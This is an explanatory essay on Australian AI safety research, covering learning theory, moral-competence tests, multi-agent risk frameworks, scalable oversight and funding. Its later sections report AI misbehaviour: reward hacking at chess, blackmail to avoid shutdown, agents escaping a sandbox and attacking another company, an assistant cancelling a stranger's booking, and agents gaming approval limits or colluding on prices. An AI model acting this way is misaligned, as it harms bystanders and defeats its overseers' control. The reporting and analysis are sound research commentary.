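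In a model with a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when w is within ε^(1/2) of zero, so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the distance is ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. For n = 10,000, the natural logarithm is 9.21, and the second term of F is 4.61 for w² and 2.30 for w⁴. The difference of 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10, so the odds favour the flatter valley by ten to one. The widths have the same ratio, since at a tolerance of 1/n the w² valley is 0.02 wide and the w⁴ valley is 0.2 wide.

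If the floor of the flat valley is raised by 0.0002, the valley fits slightly worse. With 10,000 examples, this adds 2.0 to its free energy, for a total of 4.30, which is still lower than the narrow valley's 4.61. With 20,000 examples, the totals are 6.48 for the flat valley and 4.95 for the narrow one, so the learner has switched quite suddenly from a simple, slightly wrong solution to a more exact one. Murfet and his colleagues suspected that the abrupt changes people see during the training of real networks are related to such switches.

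Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Timaeus and its collaborators estimate it by making random changes to the trained weights, favouring those that keep the loss low, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The loss rises little in a flat valley. The method recovers 1/2 and 1/4 in the two toy cases.

Jesse Hoogland, George Wang, Murfet and colleagues used such estimates to track training in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained a small two-layer language model, with about three million parameters, for 50,000 steps. They divided the run wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off and looked at what the model had learned in each stage.

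| Stage ends at about step | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 900 | Which word fragment tends to follow which |
| 6,500 | Longer common phrases |
| 8,500 | Parts that look back at the previous fragment |
| 17,000 | Copying a pattern seen earlier in the same text |
| 50,000 | No major new mechanism identified |

In the fourth stage, the model can predict "Nguyen" after "Ms" if "Ms Nguyen" appeared earlier in the text. This ability depends on parts that formed in the third stage. The loss hardly moved during the third stage, so an engineer watching only the loss curve could have missed those parts forming. The estimated coefficient also fell slightly during that stage, which would not be expected if the model's complexity always grew during training.

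This is decent evidence that the coefficient follows real changes inside a small model. It is weaker evidence that the theory explains those changes, because the theory concerns a Bayesian learner and the model was trained by gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights step by step. The researchers also looked for new abilities after they had drawn the boundaries, and it is usually possible to find some in a model that develops continually.

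Gradient Institute joined Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 to look for hidden capabilities, which are things a model can do that its developers have not tested for or do not know about. The third stage above suggests why measuring a model's internals might give some warning. The UK institute reviewed the work and encouraged the team to publish it, which Gradient promised to do in 2026. Gradient's account omits two figures a safety tester would need, which are how many hidden capabilities the method finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

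A coefficient that summarises three million weights in one number may also reveal little about a model with a trillion, and the estimates depend on how researchers set up the random jiggling. Murfet's colleagues have applied their ideas to models with billions of parameters. But Resolution, where he now works, concedes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. It also expects the theory to show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

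Much of Timaeus became Resolution, which the leaders of Timaeus and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched in June 2026. It was first called Sequent, and was announced in the post *Sequent*, by Geoffrey Irving, Alex HT and colleagues. Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics. The main office is in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from Melbourne and London. The founders want to combine learning theory with scalable oversight, methods by which a weaker overseer can judge a more capable system. Researchers at CSIRO also study scalable oversight. In principle, oversight would specify what training should aim for, and learning theory would help predict whether training can achieve it.

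They plan to hand much of the work to AI systems because they think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. They acknowledge that this may not work in time, since mistakes in research judgment are hard to catch. Their proofs would cover idealised training and would not show that any actual neural network is safe. Engineers would then try to bring real training closer to the ideal.

A month after the launch, the American funder Coefficient Giving committed US$160 million to Resolution. Its chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that US$52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. The unconditional US$108 million alone is several times the Australian AI Safety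 Institute's four-year budget.

### The MINT Lab and normative competence

If learning theory cannot determine what behaviour to aim for, researchers must work it out another way. Lazar, who had earlier led Humanising Machine Intelligence and written on the power of automated systems, launched the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at ANU in 2022. He was at first wary of how people discussed catastrophic risk. In 2023 he and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Jeremy Howard questioned whether avoiding extinction deserved priority over addressing more immediate harms. In *Science* the same year, he and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical one, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

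Lazar did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe, however. By 2025 he had co-written a paper with Tim Dubber on autonomous military cyberweapons. According to the summary on MINT Lab's site, they see such weapons as a credible path to disaster because the technology is feasible and states have reason to build it. The case shows what a sociotechnical approach adds, since a cyberweapon that obeys its commander perfectly is aligned in the narrow sense but can still shut down a hospital's electricity. Dubber and Lazar therefore proposed political measures, backup systems that work without computers, and AI for defence.

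An agent that acts with little supervision also needs what MINT Lab calls normative competence, the ability to recognise the reasons that bear on an action and to act on them. The lab's *Lab overview* divides this into four questions about a model: whether it notices what matters, connects reasons to what it has noticed, turns those reasons into a verdict, and reaches verdicts that fit together. For example, if an AI agent is filling a nursing roster and one line in a long staff file mentions that a nurse is recovering from surgery, the agent has to notice that this raises a moral question without being asked about it.

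In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models, and tallied what those tests did.

| Feature of the test | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asks the model to justify its verdict | 33 |
| Checks whether it picks out or weighs the relevant facts | 23 |
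| Checks whether it can adapt to a different moral outlook | 13 |
| Checks whether it can tell when it needs more information | 3 |
| Supplies raw information instead of a prepared case | 1 |

Moral tests with fixed cases can be unreliable because a model may have seen the cases in training. Reference answers are also a problem, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Some tests take their answers from votes on the Reddit forum that ANU researchers had used to map everyday dilemmas. A model that predicts those votes has learned the opinions of the forum's users, including their mistakes. Snoswell and colleagues prefer to judge whether a verdict is reasonable and consistent. That seems right for hard cases, but without any reference answers it would be hard to catch a model that argues fluently for something plainly wrong.

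Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) then built their own test in *Discerning What Matters*. In the first of two experiments, they gave 12 short cases from earlier papers to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. They also recruited 22 people without philosophical training and picked the best of four to six human answers for each case. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs on five questions. The win rates below, calculated from the published coefficients, are the chance that a judge would prefer the best model's answer to the human one.

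| Task | Models significantly better than the human answers | Best model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the morally relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek, Claude | 58% |
| Weigh them | GPT-4o, o1, Claude | 57% |
| Attach reasons to them | GPT-4o | 54% |
| Reach a clear conclusion | Llama | 55% |
| Spot missing information | DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4o, Gemini | 55% |

No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task. The models' advantage is small, but they were compared with the best of several people's answers, not the average person's.

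In the second experiment, the team wrote 12 new scenarios, buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. This reversed the result, with several models now significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered morally. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that the new scenarios avoided morally loaded words that might have given the models clues. This suggests that earlier tests had spared the models the hardest part of the task, which is separating the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones.

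The new cases were unpublished as well as noisier, so some of the drop could come from the loss of memorised material. Kilov and colleagues also criticise tests that treat popular opinion as the right answer, yet they let members of the public decide which answer shows more skill. In the first experiment, an average of 72% of the judges of a given pair agreed, but with about a dozen judges per pair, random choices would produce a majority of just over 60%. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the experiment does not show how current models perform, though it is a reason to test them this way.

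MINT Lab's money came increasingly from abroad. In 2021, the Australian Research Council awarded Lazar about A$1 million for his work on power. His 2024 grants totalled roughly US$2 million, all from overseas: about $1 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for research on AI agents, $500,000 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, $480,000 from the Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund, and $50,000 from OpenAI to develop a "moral conscience" for agents. The lab describes the $480,000 as support for sociotechnical AI safety.

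MINT Lab has now left too, moving to Johns Hopkins University in the third quarter of 2026. The news log on its website dates the move to January 2025, but Kilov and colleagues still gave ANU as the lab's address in their 2026 paper, and Lazar was on the programme of an ANU philosophy seminar for 11 June 2026 (Josh, 2026, *Thursday Seminar, June 11th*). Later that month, Leiter Reports' *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* (2026) reported that he had accepted the job and would start in the American autumn. In September he was co-leading a fellowship at Johns Hopkins. January 2025 may be when he agreed to go, since one of his 2024 grants was already on hold until he arrived there.

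Lazar is now also a research scientist at Resolution, alongside Murfet. The philosophers and computer scientists who worked with him on Humanising Machine Intelligence are still at ANU, and in 2025 the university was still a partner in a project on socially responsible insurance with Gradient, the University of Sydney and the insurer IAG. But the research on normative competence is now affiliated with Johns Hopkins. Aaron Snoswell, one of its main contributors, works at the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane and was never at ANU.

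### Training researchers, and keeping them

Students in Australia mostly enter the field through a supervisor who works in it. Gradient and ANU jointly train graduate students with money from the federal Next Generation Graduates Program. In 2025 their projects covered how models learn early in training and how to make groups of interacting agents reliable. Local communities include the Sydney AI Safety Space. The MINT Lab held research retreats at ANU's coastal campus at Kioloa.

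Students who want closer contact with the companies that build frontier models tend to look abroad. In late 2025, Iman Ferestade of the MINT Lab won a place on MATS, a competitive research programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Ferestade's mentor was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Such fellowships are valuable training and an efficient way for foreign employers to meet the best candidates.

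Hutter, Leike, Everitt, Cohen, Murfet and Lazar all did important work at Australian universities and then left for employers elsewhere. But this list includes only successful people, whom foreign laboratories tend to hire, and omits students who stayed or left the field. Measuring the loss would require following whole graduating classes. "Emigration" is also a slightly misleading word for those who had come to Australia from abroad. Hutter and Leike are German, Everitt is Swedish, and Lazar came to ANU from Oxford in 2011. Some people also work for foreign employers from within Australia, as Resolution's staff in Melbourne do.

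The larger worry is probably who will train new researchers. Resolution pays well above academic rates and does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that recruiting experienced researchers may reduce the opportunities for beginners. Murfet no longer holds the university post from which he could have supervised students in Melbourne who want to work on singular learning theory.

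## 2025 to 2026: the AI Safety Institute and the research it commissions

The Australian AI Safety Institute, which began operating in 2026, has hired a few people from foreign employers that often recruit Australian researchers. Its staff include people who have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, according to *AI Safety Forum*, a speech Charlton gave in Sydney in July 2026. Kate Conroy leads the institute, and Paul Salmon was due to join that month to lead its research on safety science.

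The institute tests models, advises regulators and represents Australia in international work on AI safety. It can "monitor and advise but not enforce", as a security practitioner put it in *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*. If its testers found that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, they could warn the relevant regulator but not order the company to change the product.

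In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and intelligence about risks. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had already signed a memorandum of understanding with the federal government. The company promised to share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and to take part in joint evaluations, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026).

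Charlton said in July that the institute was already testing frontier models, but it has not yet published results from a test of its own. The institute's *About us* page describes joint exercises with other countries to test how models work across languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. Australia was taking part in joint tests by July 2025, before the government announced the institute. The institute's first publication, in August 2026, was a study that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had commissioned from Gradient Institute.

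### Agents inside one organisation

That study followed one that Gradient wrote for the department in 2025. Both concern multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents interact. Tiberio Caetano, Gradient's chief scientist, told the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, began with the easiest case, where one organisation sets up and controls every agent. They described six ways such a system can fail and invented an example of each:

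- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent makes a mistake and the others build on it. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a bar chart as "105K", so a second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third books overtime and a fourth reserves a fleet of trucks.
- **Inter-agent communication failures:** information gets lost or changes meaning between agents. An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements treats this as "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout.
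- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on the same model have the same blind spots. Five fraud detectors all miss a new scheme, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce one another's errors in discussion. On a panel planning a product launch, one agent pushes for social media advertising, the rest agree, and trade shows drop off the agenda.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent makes wrong assumptions about what the others know or will do. One agent orders a huge stock of retro game consoles to meet a surge in demand, while another raises the price by 250% and kills the demand.
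- **Mixed motive dynamics:** each agent meets its own target at the organisation's expense. One agent's target is full shelves and another's is low spending on stock. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into lots of $9,999, and the company loses its bulk discounts.

Adding checkers helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose a bank uses three checkers, each of which misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss an error only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies that fail on the same cases, together they still miss 10%, so the second and third add nothing.

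Buying models from different companies may help less than the bank hopes. If half of the errors each checker misses are ones that all three miss, together they miss about 5% of errors, fifty times as many as if their misses were independent. Some overlap is likely because, as Reid and colleagues point out, different models often have similar training and learn from the same data.

They recommend testing in four stages. Developers first try the agents in simplified simulations, and then in a sandbox, a realistic setting cut off from the outside world. They then run a small pilot with extra human supervision, followed by full deployment with monitoring. In the forecasting example, testers would plant the 105K error in the sandbox and add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and trucks. They would also time how long a manager takes to trace the problem to the chart. If the results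 of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the team should find out why before continuing. Pilot results can also mislead, because close supervision may hide failures that appear once people stop watching.

Simulations leave out much of what happens in a real workplace, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 5, a rate of 2% in simulation becomes an estimate of 10% in use. But choosing the factor requires judgment, and multiplying does not help with a failure that never appeared in simulation. A system that fails in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without failing. To find rare failures, testers also need red teaming, the deliberate creation of conditions most likely to cause them.

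Much of the study concerns validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. Reid and colleagues divide this into five questions:

- Does the test cover the relevant situations (content validity)?
- Do its results predict a known real outcome (criterion validity)?
- Does it measure the intended quality and not a convenient substitute (construct validity)?
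- Do the results carry over to other settings (external validity)?
- What happens if people rely on the test and it is wrong (consequential validity)?

One of their examples is a test that measures coordination by counting the messages in which agents express agreement. A group with severe conformity bias would get an excellent score. A better test for that bias compares how often an agent criticises a proposal alone with how often it does so in a group. To test theory of mind, testers can ask each agent to predict what the others will do next and score the predictions.

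The advice is sensible, but Reid and colleagues presented no results from using it on a working system, and all the companies in their examples are fictional. They acknowledged that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies have reason to keep quiet about them. They concentrated on agents that fail through unreliability rather than deception, and considered unreliability the larger risk for organisations at the time.

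### Agents that meet other organisations' agents

A company can test all its own agents together, but it cannot do this with a supplier's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, therefore sort deployments into three settings, according to the minimum governance that the interacting agents have in common. A building firm's purchasing agent could end up in all three:

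| Setting | What the purchasing agent does | Possible failure | Some of the controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | Checks supplies with the firm's own stock agent | A false belief spreads from agent to agent | Fixed message formats, a mix of models, a return to an earlier saved state | The firm |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Negotiates with suppliers' agents in a shared marketplace | Suppliers' agents keep prices high | Shared monitoring, automatic halts | The participants together, through the marketplace |
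| Open environment: no common authority | Searches the web for the cheapest timber | One seller's agent poses as many satisfied customers | Proof of identity, detection of clusters of fake identities | Whoever builds the public infrastructure |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a public experiment in which the first failure in the table has already happened. One of several agents sharing a file system made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should contain 93 contacts. The rest treated the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and put all their effort into recovering it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been a list.

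Reid and colleagues analyse such cases as a causal chain. A risk factor, such as free-form messages that are hard to verify, makes a failure more likely, and the failure has consequences. Prevention controls act before the failure. For example, a fixed message format might have required the first agent to give the list's location. Recovery controls limit the damage, for example by returning all the agents to a state saved before the mistake. Both depend on foundational controls such as logs, and assurance activities check that all these controls work.

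The marketplace example shows why a single firm cannot apply some controls. Suppose two suppliers' agents both sell timber at $10 a metre. One raises its price by $1, the other matches it, and both keep raising their prices. Nobody told them to collude, and they never exchanged a message. Each supplier's records show only an agent responding sensibly to the market, so only someone who can see both sets of records could spot the pattern. The researchers' framework therefore assigns the task to the shared marketplace, which could look for synchronised price rises and halt trading. But competitors who pool pricing data may find it easier to collude, so a neutral body would probably have to hold the data.

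The gaps are largest in open environments, where the necessary registers of agents' identities and reputations mostly do not exist. A firm can restrict its agent to narrow tasks and a few tools, which makes the agent safer but less useful. Or it can let the agent deal only with other agents that meet the same voluntary standards, if the agent can verify that they do.

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely design agents to coordinate. Coding tools that assign parts of a job to several worker agents are an exception. Customer-facing systems often have only one agent active at a time, which hands the whole conversation to the next. The framework draws on published research and these consultations rather than on a trial in a company, and much of it concerns deployments that are still uncommon.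 The researchers offer a choice of controls without prescribing any, so each firm has to find out which ones work for it.

Agents rarely coordinate by design, but this is only mildly reassuring because they can also coordinate without being designed to. Later in 2026, Gradient Institute's *Research & Publications* described agents inside frontier laboratories that were each meant to work alone but found one another and began to cooperate without explicit instruction. The practical advice the National AI Centre drew from the study also applies to accidental encounters. In *When AI agents interact*, Solomon (2026) advises organisations to evaluate their agents together, agree on rules with other organisations before their agents interact, and assume that an anonymous counterparty might attack.

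### CSIRO's study of oversight

Failures among agents matter more because people cannot reliably check the agents' work. There is too much of it, and some is too difficult for them to judge. UK AISI gives the example of a person who rates code written by a model but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to turn such hard judgments into easier ones. For example, a second model might point out possible errors, or two models might debate the answer in front of a human judge.

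An AI system's answer can be correct and still mislead the person overseeing the system. *Epistemic safety in scalable oversight* (October 2026) proposes a framework, benchmarks and metrics for measuring this problem. The paper comes from a project led by CSIRO with support from the Australian AI Safety Institute and British partners.

A correct answer can mislead if the reason given for it is wrong. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether a footbridge can carry a crowd. The system correctly answers yes, but says this is because the steel is a strong grade. The steel is ordinary, and the bridge is safe because it is short. The engineer now has a false belief about the steel and may wrongly approve a longer bridge made of it. A benchmark that marks only final answers would still give the system full marks.

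To catch this, testers need to assess the overseer's judgement as well as the answer. They could ask the engineer to assess the longer bridge alone and compare her result with those of engineers who never used the system. They could also compare her confidence with her accuracy over many cases. If she is 90% sure on average but right only 70% of the time, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points, even if she was right about the footbridge.

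Liming Zhu, the CSIRO research director who co-wrote its catalogue of engineering patterns, thinks alignment cannot depend on making a single AI system perfectly trustworthy. In CSIRO's *The decades-old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026), he asked how much judgment should come from a separate supervision system, and whether the model's maker or the organisation or country using the model should control that system. The answer matters to Australia because it mostly uses models made elsewhere.

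### Frontier risks and present harms

Charlton described AI safety as having two "horizons". The near one includes apps that are unsafe for children, harmful surveillance of workers, and automated welfare decisions that nobody can explain. The other includes the spread of knowledge useful for biological weapons, and systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. He wants regulators to handle the near-term harms through the laws they already enforce, while the institute's main task is to understand frontier AI.

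One can object that present harms are certain and the regulators responsible for them are short of resources. The government says people who buy AI products already have the same protections as buyers of anything else. Its review of consumer law found only minor points to clarify, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. But rights are of little use without enforcement, and the Human Technology Institute had called enforcement rare for facial recognition.

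Charlton replied that by the time the evidence for a frontier risk is undeniable, it may be too late to act. That argument alone would justify preparing for any imaginable disaster, so he also cited two experiments. In one, a model that was losing at chess hacked the files that stored the pieces' positions. In the other, a model chose blackmail in 96% of trials after learning that an executive planned to shut it down. Charlton stressed that the blackmail test was a simulation and that researchers were discovering these behaviours before they appeared outside testing.

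The following month, Zhu described two incidents that undermined that reassurance. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, inferred that another company, Hugging Face, might have the answers to their test, and attacked its systems. In the second, an Australian who had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes wanted to move up a waiting list, and the assistant cancelled a stranger's reservation.

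The gym case shows that the two horizons overlap. The assistant pursued a goal in a way its user had not intended, which is what frontier risk researchers worry about, and the victim was an ordinary customer. Research on such failures is therefore useful for both horizons, but money spent on testing models cannot also pay for investigators at the privacy commissioner's office. The institute's focus on the frontier is reasonable if regulators get enough money to do the rest of the work, but the government has not yet shown that they will.

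### Who pays for the research

Gradient calls itself independent, but it relies on grants from the insurer IAG, and the federal government paid for both multi-agent studies. Gradient also lobbied for the AI Safety Institute and then wrote its first publication. CSIRO's researchers work directly for the government.

There are reasons not to make too much of this. Gradient owns the copyright in the 2026 study and takes full responsibility for it, while the department does not vouch for its accuracy. Anyone can read the work and criticise it. The work also includes at least one warning that was inconvenient for a government. In 2025 Reid and colleagues wrote that using a single model across all departments might look prudent but could let one flaw cause failures in all of them.

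But funders can influence which questions researchers ask without changing the answers. The 2026 study explains how organisations can deploy agents more safely and makes no policy recommendations. That scope suits companies that want to use agents and a government that has rejected an AI act. Gradient might well have chosen the same scope without the department's money, but the published work doesn't show whether it would have.

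Technology companies' money is a further concern. Alongside its agreement with the government, Anthropic announced A$3 million in credits for using its models at four Australian research institutions, including ANU. GovTech Review reported that the credits support areas such as genomics, children's medicine and computing education, so they do not pay anyone to assess Anthropic's safety. The company's agreement with the institute is a more serious problem, because the institute has no regulatory power over Anthropic and testers who rely on a company's cooperation have a reason not to embarrass it. The most convincing sign of independence would be an unfavourable test result about a company that has signed such an agreement.

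Independent review is also difficult because the same people are involved in several projects. Zhu commented on drafts of Gradient's 2025 study. Alexander Saeri of the MIT AI Risk Repository and Gradient's own head, Bill Simpson-Young, commented on its 2026 study. Zhu also represented Australia on the expert panel for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which Gradient contributed, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

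Australia's AI safety community is small. The Australian AI Safety Forum, which the institute sponsors, drew 329 participants and 79 speakers to the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 July 2026, roughly three times the scale of the first forum in 2024. Many attendees work in government, business or advocacy, so the number who do safety research for a living is probably much smaller. This makes it hard to find qualified reviewers who have never worked with the researchers they are reviewing or taken money from the same funder.
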